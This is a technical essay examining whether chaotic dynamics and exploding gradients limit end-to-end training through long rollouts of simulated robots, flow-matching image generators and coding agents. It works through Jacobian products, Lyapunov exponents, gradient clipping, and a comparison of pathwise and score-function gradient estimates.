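# Whether chaotic dynamics limit end-to-end training through long agent rollouts

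## What the question is: rollouts, gradients and chaos

Many machine-learning systems produce their output in a long series of steps, each starting where the last one ended. A simulated robot crosses a floor in hundreds of small movements. An image generator turns random noise into a picture through repeated corrections. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, repairs a program one command at a time. Each such run is a *rollout*, and the number of steps in it is its *horizon*. *End-to-end training* adjusts the system's parameters based on the outcome of the whole rollout, without separate targets for individual steps.

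Training usually adjusts the parameters using the gradient, the list of derivatives of the final score with respect to each parameter. Over a long rollout these derivatives can become enormous. A small change to a parameter shifts the first state slightly, which shifts the second, and in a chaotic system the difference grows exponentially. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting failure in robot simulation, molecular dynamics and learned optimisers (networks that train other networks), and traces discussion of it back to climate modelling around 2000. The paper recommends trying methods that don't use derivatives in such cases. A stronger claim is that chaos makes some long-run behaviours impossible to learn through end-to-end training.

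### One recurrence for a robot, an image and a repository

Let $s_t$ be the state after $t$ steps, meaning everything that the next step depends on, and let $\theta$ be the trainable parameters. A rollout is then a recurrence, and its loss is a sum over steps:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \theta), \qquad L(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(s_t).$$

The function $f$ carries out one step, $T$ is the horizon, and the loss $\ell_t$ scores the state at step $t$, with lower scores better. A reward is a loss with its sign reversed. If only the final result counts, every $\ell_t$ except the last is zero.

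For a simulated robot, the state holds the positions and velocities of the body parts. A *policy*, usually a neural network with weights $\theta$, reads the state and outputs an action, such as a set of motor torques, and a physics simulator computes the next state. So $f$ contains both the policy and the simulator, which form a *closed loop*. Metz and colleagues tried to teach the Ant, a four-legged robot in the simulator Brax, to walk by differentiating through 400 simulator steps.

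Image generators of the flow-matching kind have the same form. The state is an unfinished image $x$, at first pure noise. At each step a network with weights $\theta$ predicts a velocity $v_\theta(x)$, the direction in which the image should change, and the generator moves the image a short way along it:

$$x_{i-1} = x_i - (\sigma_i - \sigma_{i-1})\, v_\theta(x_i).$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the noise level at step $i$, and the index counts down to the finished picture $x_0$. A second network then scores the picture, for instance on how well it matches the prompt. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) points out that the whole chain is differentiable, so standard software can in principle compute the derivative of the score with respect to the weights. Using fewer steps would shorten the chain, but according to *LeapAlign* (2026) it leaves the images noisy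 or blurry, which makes their scores unreliable.

In a coding agent's rollout, the state consists of the agent's history and the current contents of the files. In *Turning Interaction History into Execution State*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat the history as a growing list that opens with the task and then alternates between the agent's commands and their outputs. At each step, the model reads the history and samples a command from its probabilities, and the computer runs it. Such histories reach hundreds of commands and outputs. The agents studied in *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) receive a checkable reward only when the sequence is complete.

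The recurrence can include the random choice of command as a third input, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \theta, \xi_t)$, and once the draws $\xi_t$ are given, the rollout is deterministic again. Text is harder to handle because it changes by whole words or fragments of words, so the derivative of one text with respect to the text before it does not exist. The next few paragraphs apply directly to the robot and the image generator, but at best by analogy to the coding agent.

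### The gradient of three steps

The *Jacobian* $J_t = \partial s_{t+1} / \partial s_t$ is the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in one state into the resulting change in the next. Write $B_t$ for the direct effect of the parameters on $s_t$, through the single step that produced it, with the previous state held constant. If the starting state $s_0$ does not depend on $\theta$, the chain rule gives for the first three steps

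$$\frac{ds_1}{d\theta} = B_1,$$

$$\frac{ds_2}{d\theta} = B_2 + J_1 B_1,$$

$$\frac{ds_3}{d\theta} = B_3 + J_2 B_2 + J_2 J_1 B_1.$$

The parameters influence $s_3$ three times over. They act on the third step directly, they act on the second step and the effect passes through one Jacobian, and they act on the first step and the effect passes through two. The pattern continues, and the gradient of the whole loss is

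$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial s_t} \sum_{k=1}^{t} \big( J_{t-1} J_{t-2} \cdots J_k \big) B_k,$$

where the product for $k = t$ is empty and counts as the identity matrix. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, wrote the gradient in this sum-of-products form because it shows where the trouble lies. Each term measures how the parameters at step $k$ affect the loss at step $t$, and the further apart the two steps are, the more matrices stand between them.

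With a horizon of 400, the longest product has 399 factors. If each factor stretches some direction by ten per cent, the product stretches it about $3 \times 10^{16}$-fold, and the gradient *explodes*. If each factor shrinks the direction by ten per cent, the product shrinks it to about $6 \times 10^{-19}$ of its original size, and the gradient *vanishes*, so the early steps contribute almost nothing to the training signal.

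For a robot, the policy has a hand in these factors. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, keep the two halves of the loop apart, with a simulator $\phi(s, a)$ that takes a state and an action and a policy $\pi(s, \theta)$ that supplies the action. The Jacobian of the closed loop is then

$$J = \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}.$$

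The first term comes from the body and the floor. The second comes from the policy's reaction to a disturbance, and it can cancel part of the first or add to it. Whether the gradient explodes therefore depends on both the robot and its policy, and can change during training. The image generator's Jacobian is $I - (\sigma_i - \sigma_{i-1})\, \partial v_\theta / \partial x$, the identity matrix plus a correction that is small when the steps are short.

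*Backpropagation through time* is the standard way of computing the gradient. It treats the rollout as one very deep network, with a layer for each step and the same parameters in every layer. A forward pass runs the rollout and stores the states. A backward pass then starts from the last loss with $g_T = \partial \ell_T / \partial s_T$ and works towards the beginning:

$$g_t = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial s_t} + g_{t+1} J_t, \qquad \frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t B_t.$$

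The procedure multiplies a vector by one matrix at a time, so it never has to build the long matrix product, but the vector grows or shrinks as the product would. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021) note in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* that memory use rises in proportion to the horizon. This is another reason practitioners often use *truncated backpropagation*, which carries the derivatives back through only a fixed number of steps.

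### Lyapunov exponents, chaos and a one-line example

The mathematics of chaos starts from the same product. Displace the starting state by a tiny amount $\delta_0$, and after $T$ steps the displacement is approximately $J_{T-1} \cdots J_0\, \delta_0$. The largest *Lyapunov exponent* is the average exponential rate of this growth per step:

$$\lambda = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \ln \big\lVert J_{T-1} J_{T-2} \cdots J_0 \big\rVert.$$

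If $\lambda$ is negative, nearby trajectories converge. If it is positive, they separate roughly as $e^{\lambda T}$ while they remain close. *Chaos* is bounded motion in which nearby trajectories separate exponentially. Because the motion is bounded, the trajectories repeatedly fold back over the same region, without settling into a cycle. A positive exponent alone does not make a system chaotic. For example, the rule $s_{t+1} = 2 s_t$ has exponent $\ln 2$ but grows without bound. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, point out that the Jacobian product that defines the Lyapunov exponent also appears in the gradient of the training loss.

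The logistic map, a textbook example of chaos, lets one check all this by hand. The state is a single number between 0 and 1, and the rule is

$$s_{t+1} = 4 s_t (1 - s_t).$$

The Jacobian is the ordinary derivative $4(1 - 2 s_t)$. From $s_0 = 0.2$ the next states are 0.64, 0.9216 and about 0.289. The derivatives along the way are 2.4, −1.12 and −3.37, and their product is about 9.07. That is close to $2^3$, and a change of variable explains why. Put $s = \sin^2 \varphi$. Then $4 \sin^2 \varphi \cos^2 \varphi = \sin^2 2\varphi$, so each step of the map only doubles the angle $\varphi$. After $n$ steps

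$$\frac{ds_n}{ds_0} = 2^n\, \frac{\sin(2^{n+1} \varphi_0)}{\sin(2 \varphi_0)}.$$

A small difference in $s$ doubles at each step on average, though the factor varies from step to step and the difference shrinks near $s = 0.5$. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

Two starting states that differ by $10^{-10}$ will differ by order one after about 33 steps, since $2^{33}$ is about $8.6 \times 10^9$. The difference then stops growing because both states must stay between 0 and 1, but the derivative keeps growing and is of order $10^{15}$ over 50 steps. If the starting point moves by 0.001, the derivative predicts a change of about $10^{12}$ in a quantity that cannot change by more than 1. The derivative is correct, but only for changes smaller than about $10^{-15}$. Plotted against $s_0$, $s_{50}$ has $2^{49}$ humps, more than $5 \times 10^{14}$, and the gradient points toward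 the top of whichever hump $s_0$ is on.

If we replace the 4 with a trainable parameter $r$ and differentiate with respect to $r$ instead of the starting state, the derivative is $ds_{t+1}/dr = s_t(1 - s_t) + r(1 - 2 s_t)\, ds_t/dr$. The first term is the $B$ of the general formula and the factor $r(1 - 2 s_t)$ is the Jacobian, so the same large products build up near $r = 4$.

### Estimating a gradient when chance is involved

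Most rollouts contain some randomness, such as noise in a robot's actions, the random image a generator starts from, or the sampling of words. Training then tries to minimize the expected loss, which is the loss averaged over all possible random draws, using a gradient estimated from a limited number of rollouts.

The *pathwise gradient*, also called the reparameterisation gradient or the first-order gradient, is computed by holding the random draws of each rollout fixed, differentiating through all the steps as above, and averaging the result over many rollouts. It requires a differentiable step function and includes the full Jacobian product.

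The *score-function gradient*, also known as REINFORCE or the policy gradient, does not differentiate the environment. It weights the derivative of each action's log-probability by the reward that followed, so that actions which came before good results become more likely:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t \Big].$$

In this formula, $J$ without a subscript is the expected total reward, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $R_t$ is the reward from step $t$ onwards. The formula doesn't contain the environment's Jacobians, so the method also works when the state is text. *Closed-loop policy optimisation for cylinder wake control via differentiable simulation* (2026) compares the two estimators on one task, controlling the flow behind a cylinder. Its pathwise version cuts the chain of derivatives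 at regular intervals to reduce the risk of exploding gradients.

*Evolution strategies* perturb the parameters instead of the actions. The method draws $N$ random perturbations $\epsilon_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, runs the system with each set of perturbed parameters, and combines the losses as $\frac{1}{N\sigma^2} \sum_i \epsilon_i L(\theta + \epsilon_i)$. This estimates the gradient of a *smoothed objective*, the loss averaged over random perturbations of $\theta$. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models with billions of parameters and needed only thirty perturbed copies of the model per update.

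Any such estimate can suffer from bias and variance. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) covers both. *Bias* is the gap between the true gradient and the average of many repeated estimates. *Variance* measures how widely single estimates scatter around their average. Using more rollouts reduces the scatter, with the typical error falling as one over the square root of their number, but it doesn't reduce the bias. An unbiased estimate can therefore still be useless at any practical sample size if its variance is large enough.

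### The argument

With these terms the case that chaos limits end-to-end training fits into four premises and a conclusion.

1. Derivatives carried back through chaotic rollouts grow exponentially with the horizon.
2. Such derivatives give no usable update at an affordable cost.
3. Each way round the problem loses something that training needs.
4. The rollouts of real agents are of this kind.
5. So end-to-end training cannot reliably produce some long-run behaviours.

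Each premise can fail while the others stand, and the evidence for them is of very different quality.

Premise 1 is the closest to a theorem, since Mikhaeil and colleagues prove it for the common families of recurrent neural networks. In practice, though, the amount of growth depends on the exponent multiplied by the horizon. With an exponent of 0.01 per step, a rollout of 100 steps magnifies a disturbance less than threefold, even if the system is chaotic. The loss also affects the gradient, because its derivative multiplies the Jacobian product. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) compares two training objectives that differ only in how they score predictions, using models that predict a system's motion by feeding their own predictions back in. One objective produced gradients too large for the computer to represent on every chaotic system tested, while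 the other limited the growth.

Premise 2 is about how much computation the gradient estimate takes, and the logistic map shows how large that can be. Suppose the starting state is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001, centred anywhere well inside the interval. The average of $s_{50}$ is then almost exactly one half wherever the centre lies, so the true gradient of the average is practically zero. The pathwise estimate averages numbers of order $10^{15}$ with both signs, so it would need about $10^{30}$ rollouts to bring the typical error down to 1, even though the average itself is smooth. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) argues more generally that single trajectories diverge but the distribution of outcomes often stays regular, and that the distribution of returns varies smoothly under mild stability assumptions.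 If so, there may be a good gradient to follow, and the difficulty lies in the method of estimating it.

The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3, that avoiding these gradients means giving up something training needs. Truncated backpropagation drops the influence of early actions on late results. Sampling methods such as evolution strategies discard the information in the derivatives and may need extra rollouts to compensate. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes predicting a whole block of steps in one call to a learned model of the environment, which avoids a long chain of Jacobians. Each method gives something up, but training on a given task may not need it. For the Ant robot, the first two premises held but the third did not, so the conclusion did not follow. Metz and colleagues report that PPO, a widely used method of the score-function type, easily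 beat every policy they had trained with backpropagated gradients.

Premise 4 is the least settled, especially for language model agents, whose states have no Jacobian. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call language models before reinforcement learning "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". They ran 2025 models at least 30 times on each problem and split the errors into a consistent part and a part that varied from run to run. The varying share rose with the length of the reasoning and the number of actions. Even within a single task on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, runs with more actions than the task's median had less consistent errors than shorter runs, at a similar average score. This pattern is compatible with chaos but does not establish it, because a language model draws fresh random numbers at every step, and the effects of those draws can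 accumulate and scatter the runs without any small difference growing exponentially.

Long agent rollouts also pose a difficulty unrelated to exponents, the problem of *credit assignment*. *SERO* (2026) notes that when the only reward comes at the end, it is hard to infer an individual action's contribution from the outcome. This would be true even if every pair of nearby trajectories converged. End-to-end training over hundreds of steps may therefore fail because there is too little information about which steps mattered, and such a failure would not be evidence for premise 1 or premise 4.

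## When derivatives grow exponentially with rollout length

Premise 1 links chaos in the rollout to exponential growth of the gradient with the horizon. Someone watching a training run sees only the gradient, often at a single horizon. A very large gradient may come from chaos, but it may also come from an unstable equilibrium that the rollout is moving away from, or from a single step with a very large derivative.

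### Large gradients with and without chaos

Derivatives can grow exponentially for several steps even when the dynamics are not chaotic. One example is a single-number state that follows the rule $s_{t+1} = \tanh(2 s_t)$. The rule has an unstable equilibrium at zero, where its slope is 2. A state close to zero roughly doubles its distance from zero at each step, then settles near 0.96 or −0.96, depending on the side it started from. If $s_0 = 0.001$, the derivative $ds_t/ds_0$ roughly doubles per step at first, peaks at about 370 after nine steps and drops below 1 after fourteen. The gradient would therefore appear to explode in a nine-step rollout and vanish in a twenty-step one. This trajectory has a Lyapunov exponent of about −1.8. A trajectory that stayed exactly at zero would have a positive exponent, $\ln 2$, but it would not be chaotic either, because the state never changes.

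Zero also separates two *basins of attraction*, each a set of starting states that lead to the same long-run behaviour. Pascanu and colleagues argue that crossing such a boundary is enough to make the gradient explode. Changing a parameter can cause a crossing by moving the boundary past a fixed starting state. It can also cause a *bifurcation*, in which an attractor (a long-run behaviour that nearby trajectories approach) appears, disappears or changes form. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) located bifurcations in piecewise-linear recurrent networks and found that steep cliffs in the training loss closely overlapped them. But Pascanu and colleagues note that a bifurcation does not disturb learning if the state lies in the basin of an attractor that the bifurcation leaves unchanged.

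A single steep step can make the gradient large, but it does not make the gradient grow with the length of the rollout. When a robot's foot hits a hard floor, its velocity changes abruptly, and the Jacobian of that step may amplify a disturbance a thousandfold. If the other steps neither amplify nor shrink the disturbance, the impact makes the gradient a thousand times larger whether the horizon is 10 steps or 1,000.

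*Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of differentiable simulators, compares the effects of single and repeated impacts on gradients. Shu and colleagues threw a simulated chain of masses and springs at a wall many times, varying the launch by about one part in a million, and measured how widely the gradients scattered. With one wall, the chain bounced once and flew away, and the scatter stayed at its 40-step level for the rest of the run. With a second wall behind it, the chain kept bouncing, and the scatter grew about seventyfold between steps 40 and 1,300, doubling roughly every 200 steps. Shu and colleagues did not measure a Lyapunov exponent and say that the result does not establish chaos. Even if the growth were exponential, it would be slow, less than threefold over 300 steps.

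### How the state stays bounded while the derivative explodes

On the logistic map, the gap between two trajectories stopped growing while the derivative did not. A simpler rule, "double the number and drop the whole part", shows why. Each step stretches the interval from 0 to 1 to twice its length, cuts it in half and lays one half over the other. Cutting and restacking shift the states without changing the slope, so away from the cut the derivative is exactly 2 at each step and $2^n$ after $n$ steps. Smooth systems fold instead of cutting. Both operations limit the gap between two trajectories, but not the derivative, which describes an infinitely small gap.

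In a system with many state variables, small displacements can grow in some directions and shrink in others. A system with $N$ variables has $N$ Lyapunov exponents, called its *Lyapunov spectrum*, and the largest usually determines how fast the gradient grows. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020) computed the whole spectrum for large random networks in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*. They followed a set of small, perpendicular displacements along a trajectory, multiplying them by the Jacobian at each step. This multiplication gradually turns all the displacements towards the fastest-growing direction, so they used a QR decomposition at regular intervals to make them perpendicular again. The decomposition also gives the amount each displacement has stretched, and the average logarithm of that amount gives the corresponding exponent.

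In these networks, the average exponent was negative even when the largest was positive. A small ball of starting states therefore shrinks in volume while stretching in a minority of directions. It ends up as a thin, folded sheet inside a bounded region, and the gradient grows along the sheet.

Bounded states don't prevent exponential gradient growth in ordinary layered networks either. Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017), in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, tested seven common designs with 50 layers of random weights. In four of them, the gradient, measured relative to the size of the activations, grew almost exactly exponentially from layer to layer. Some of these four had normalisation layers, which keep the activations in a fixed range.

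The same paper argues that growing Jacobians are not always a problem. Changing the units of each layer in a network that trains well can make its Jacobians grow at any chosen rate, but training proceeds exactly as before if the updates are rescaled to match. This requires different units at every layer, however. In a rollout the state normally has the same units throughout, and a fixed change of units cancels between each Jacobian and the next. Measuring the state differently therefore cannot remove a positive Lyapunov exponent.

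### Why the eigenvalues of single Jacobians do not settle the matter

A natural test for exploding gradients is to look at the Jacobian of one step and see whether any eigenvalue is larger than 1 in absolute value. For a rollout whose Jacobian changes from step to step, this test can fail completely. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

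Both $A$ and $B$ have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice in a row reduces any disturbance to zero. But $B$ moves a disturbance from the first variable to the second and doubles it, and $A$ moves it back, doubling it again. A rollout that alternates between them multiplies the disturbance by 4 every two steps, so its Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 2$.

The test can also give a false alarm. The diagonal matrices with entries $(2, \tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac14, 2)$ each have an eigenvalue of 2, but their product halves every vector.

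Singular values give a more reliable test, but they can only rule growth out. The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If it never exceeds 1 at any step, the product cannot grow. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) uses this to prove that a chaotic orbit must pass through at least one Jacobian with a largest singular value above 1. The matrices $A$ and $B$ each have a largest singular value of 2. The two diagonal matrices whose product shrinks also have largest singular values above 1, so the condition is necessary for growth but not sufficient.

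When every step has the same Jacobian, its eigenvalues determine the long-run behaviour. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) makes this point about linear state-space models, in which the state at each step is a fixed matrix times the previous state, plus an input. Such models cannot have gradients that explode because of chaos. Metz and colleagues also reason from eigenvalues in their appendix, but only for matrices that change slowly from step to step. A robot's Jacobian can change abruptly when a foot touches the ground, so one has to measure the whole product of Jacobians, as Metz and colleagues also did.

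### From exploding gradients to Lyapunov exponents

Researchers knew of this problem before they connected it with chaos. Hochreiter described exploding and vanishing gradients in his 1991 diploma thesis, and in 1993 Doya suggested that bifurcations might cause the explosions. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi analysed both problems in *Learning long-term dependencies with gradient descent is difficult* (1994), with a derivation for a single hidden unit.

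Pascanu and colleagues extended the derivation to networks with a full matrix of recurrent weights $W$. The Jacobian of such a network is $W$ multiplied by a diagonal matrix of the activation functions' slopes, which never exceed some constant $\gamma$. Gradients can therefore explode only if the size of $W$ exceeds $1/\gamma$. The paper measures that size by the largest eigenvalue of $W$, but the inequality in its proof bounds the largest singular value, and the two agree only for special matrices such as symmetric ones. Mikhaeil and colleagues give the corresponding condition for chaos as $\lVert W \rVert \gamma > 1$, which requires a norm above 1 for tanh units and above 4 for sigmoid units, whose slope is at most a quarter.

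Pascanu and colleagues mentioned chaos but did not treat it in depth. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) traces the next steps to work on recurrent networks around 2020, including work by Engelken and colleagues that used Lyapunov spectra to measure how much information a network retains. There was still no proof that chaos in the network forces the training gradient to diverge.

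### What the theorem covers

Mikhaeil and colleagues proved that when a recurrent network has a chaotic attractor, the Jacobian product between two states grows exponentially with the number of steps between them, and the gradient of the loss diverges as the horizon goes to infinity. Both results hold for almost every starting state in the attractor's basin.

By definition, a positive Lyapunov exponent means that the norm of the Jacobian product grows without limit. Oseledets's theorem, a general result about matrix products along trajectories, implies that almost every starting state in the attractor's basin has the same exponent as the attractor. At least one entry of the product therefore grows without limit, and so does the gradient with respect to a parameter that acts directly on the corresponding unit.

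The first half of the theorem holds for any differentiable rule in which the next state depends on the current one, with or without outside input, so it would apply to a simulated robot and its policy. The second half, about the gradient of the loss, covers standard recurrent networks, piecewise-linear ones, and LSTMs and GRUs, which use gates to protect stored information. For units with a kink, such as ReLUs, the trajectory must never land exactly on the kink. The last step of the proof also assumes that the growing term does not cancel against the other terms of the gradient. Such a cancellation would be unlikely for most losses, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

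Two companion theorems cover non-chaotic motion. If the network converges to a stable fixed point or cycle, the gradient stays bounded in the limit. If it converges to quasi-periodic motion, a combination of rhythms that never quite repeats, the Jacobian product may grow or shrink, but more slowly than any exponential. According to the appendix, unstable orbits with a positive exponent, including those that diverge to infinity, also have exploding gradients. Chaos is therefore sufficient for an exploding gradient but not necessary.

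All these results concern the limit of an infinite horizon, so they don't give a number of steps at which training fails. The tanh rule shows that a gradient can be bounded in the limit and still pass through a large peak. The relevant quantity at a finite horizon is the time a small disturbance takes to double, $\ln 2 / \lambda$. For the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection and a standard example of chaos, Mikhaeil and colleagues put this time at about 46 simulation steps. At that rate, a derivative grows less than fivefold over 100 steps, about 400-fold over 400 steps, and about $10^{13}$-fold over 2,000 steps.

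### A robot, a learned optimiser and a box of disks

The theorem assumes a positive exponent. Researchers have to measure whether the systems people want to train have one, and the best-known attempt is Metz and colleagues' 2021 experiments.

They began with the Ant robot. With the random draws fixed, they moved the policy's weights along one random direction and plotted the loss for rollouts of different lengths. The curve was smooth for short rollouts and became jagged as they added steps. Averaging over the policy's random draws made an eight-step curve much smoother. But the variance of the gradient across draws still grew exponentially with rollout length, and it depended strongly on where along the line they measured it. They did all of this in double precision.

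The second system was a learned optimiser. Each step of its rollout is one update to the weights of another network, a small classifier of handwritten digits, and the loss is the classifier's average error over the whole run. With long rollouts, the loss surface had both smooth and jagged regions. At some settings of the optimiser's weights the gradient variance grew modestly, while at others it grew exponentially. The plotted example was not typical. Metz and colleagues chose it from ten candidates to show the instability, and they report that many random directions were flat. The experiment shows that unstable regions exist, but it does not measure how much of the parameter space they fill.

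In the third experiment, disks of two sizes start at random positions in a box, and an algorithm moves them in steps until they reach a low-energy packing. Metz and colleagues differentiated the final energy with respect to the diameter of the smaller disks. As the number of steps increased, up to 256, the variance of this derivative grew quickly, especially for the smallest diameters, even though the average energy varied smoothly. Earlier work had successfully tuned the diameter with the same method, but it started close to a stable packing.

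The random-start case isn't strictly chaotic, though Metz and colleagues call it that because a small change in the starting positions leads to a different packing. Each run is settling into an energy minimum, and a rollout that comes to rest there has no positive Lyapunov exponent in the long run. The disks are more like the tanh rule, but with a vast number of basins instead of two. The distinction may make little difference when training through 256 steps, but it means that one of the three standard examples shows exploding gradients without chaos in the strict sense.

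Metz and colleagues then measured the Ant's Jacobians at two settings of the policy weights. With an ordinary random initialisation, many eigenvalues of the single-step Jacobian were larger than 1, and both the largest eigenvalue of the accumulated product and the gradient grew exponentially. When they multiplied the same initial weights by 0.01, many eigenvalues were close to 1, the product grew little or not at all, and the gradient stayed under control.

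Only the policy had changed in the closed loop. A network with weights a hundred times smaller gives nearly the same output for every state, so it hardly reacts to a disturbance and cannot amplify one.

This result is weaker than it may look, because Metz and colleagues chose the factor of 0.01 to keep the gradient from exploding. A policy that barely reacts to its state is unlikely to walk well. They also warn that the stable regions of such systems are often uninteresting and that optimisation tends to move towards instability.

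### Why shortening the gradient does not rescue it

The usual remedy for an exploding gradient is *gradient clipping*. Pascanu and colleagues proposed the common form. Whenever the gradient $g$ is longer than a threshold $c$, the training program shortens it to length $c$ and leaves its direction alone:

$$g \leftarrow \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\, g \qquad \text{if } \lVert g \rVert > c.$$

They justify clipping by the shape of the loss surface. In the linear model $x_t = x_0 w^t$, the first derivative with respect to $w$ is $t x_0 w^{t-1}$ and the second is $t(t-1) x_0 w^{t-2}$, so the slope and the curvature explode together. The surface then has a steep wall next to a wide, smooth valley. An unclipped step at the wall throws the parameters far away. Clipping shortens the step so that they land back in the valley, where ordinary training can continue. On Nottingham, a collection of folk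 tunes, clipping reduced a recurrent network's test error in predicting the next notes from 3.80 to 3.48 in negative log-likelihood per step.

Metz and colleagues tried a range of clipping strengths and learning rates on the Ant, but no combination gave positive performance. Cutting the chain of derivatives at suitable intervals did produce walking policies. Mikhaeil and colleagues saw a similar failure of clipping when they trained recurrent networks to reproduce chaotic systems, including the Lorenz system and a temperature record from a German weather station. Networks trained with clipping did much worse than networks whose state was reset to the data at intervals matched to the Lyapunov exponent, even when the networks were LSTMs, which are designed to ease the gradient problem.

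Clipping probably doesn't help here because a chaotic loss surface has a great many walls and no wide valley beside them. Clipping corrects the gradient's length but not its direction, which is also useless on such a surface. On the logistic map after 50 steps, for example, a clipped gradient still points only up the nearest hump.

A gradient can point in the wrong direction even when its length doesn't explode. Shu and colleagues computed the same gradient in single and double precision for a falling chain with no walls. The chain's sensitivity to the stiffness of its springs varied only fifteenfold over 300 steps. Yet the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell to 0.79 at 80 steps. At 320 steps it was 0.48 on one machine and 0.25 on another. The two losses differed by at most about two parts in ten thousand. Rounding errors in the simulated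 motion caused nearly all of the disagreement between the gradients. The gradient's length did not show the problem, so it would never have triggered clipping.

### Which parameter settings the premise applies to

In random networks, derivatives switch sharply between shrinking and growing as the network's settings change. Engelken and colleagues describe this transition for recurrent networks with a coupling strength $g$, which sets the typical size of the connections. In very large networks, all activity dies away when $g$ is below 1 and is chaotic when $g$ is above 1. Input that varies over time can greatly weaken the chaos, so a network may be much less chaotic when it receives data than when it runs on its own.

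Layered networks have a similar line. Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*, start from an earlier approximate result for wide ReLU networks with $L$ layers and random weights of variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, where $n$ is the width. The norm of the Jacobian from input to output is then roughly proportional to

$$L \left( \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2} \right)^{L}.$$

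At $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, the norm grows only in proportion to the depth. For a 50-layer network, the norm is more than a hundred times larger at 2.2 than at 2, and about $10^{15}$ times larger at 4. Dadoun and colleagues prove that suitably rescaled sparse networks and networks with weakly correlated weights behave like the $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ case when they are wide enough. However, a layered network uses new weights at every layer, while a rollout reuses the same weights at every step, so the formula is only a guide to how abruptly the behaviour can change.

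These results describe networks before training, and training changes the weights. *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026) measured the effect of training on a recurrent network that read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time in scrambled order. The study computed Jacobian products along 100 real input sequences and estimated the largest exponent from their growth over 50 steps or more. Training brought the network closer to the point where derivatives neither grow nor shrink. The network's design favours that outcome, so the result doesn't carry over to a robot's policy, but it shows that training doesn't have to push a system into chaos.

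Premise 1 therefore holds for parameter settings where the closed loop is chaotic and the exponent times the horizon is well above 1. It does not hold for a task as a whole, because the same robot's gradient can explode under one policy and stay moderate under another. Metz and colleagues measured Jacobians under two untrained policies, so their results don't show whether a good walking policy would be chaotic or stable. Even if it were stable, training might have to pass through a chaotic region of parameter space to reach it.

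## Derivative-based and sampling-based gradient estimates compared

According to premise 2, exploding derivatives give no usable update with a practical amount of computation. But the gradient of the average loss can still be modest, as the logistic map showed. The pathwise and score-function methods both estimate this gradient, but from different information, so one can work where the other fails.

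### Two estimates of the same slope

Suppose we draw $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the parameter being trained and $\varphi(x)$ is the loss. Training requires the derivative of the average loss $F(\mu) = \mathbb{E}[\varphi(x)]$. Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) derive both the derivative-based and sampling-based estimates for this case in *PIPPS* before applying them to robots.

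For the pathwise estimate, write $x = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a standard normal draw. With $\epsilon$ held fixed, $x$ moves one for one with $\mu$, so

$$\frac{dF}{d\mu} = \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi'(\mu + \sigma\epsilon)\big].$$

The score-function estimate leaves the loss alone and differentiates the probability density $p(x;\mu)$:

$$\frac{dF}{d\mu} = \int \varphi(x)\, \frac{\partial p}{\partial \mu}\, dx = \mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi(x)\, \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \mu}\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi(x)\, \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big].$$

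The second step multiplies and divides by $p$, which turns the integral into an average over draws. The estimate no longer contains the slope $\varphi'$ and uses only the value of the loss at each draw and which side of the centre the draw fell on.

*A unified view of likelihood ratio and reparameterization gradients* (Parmas, 2019) connects the two through the divergence theorem, which in one dimension is integration by parts. Moving the centre of a normal density to the right has the same effect as moving $x$ to the left, so $\partial p/\partial\mu = -\partial p/\partial x$. Integration by parts shifts the derivative from $\varphi$ to $p$ and converts the first formula into the second, provided that $\varphi$ has no jumps.

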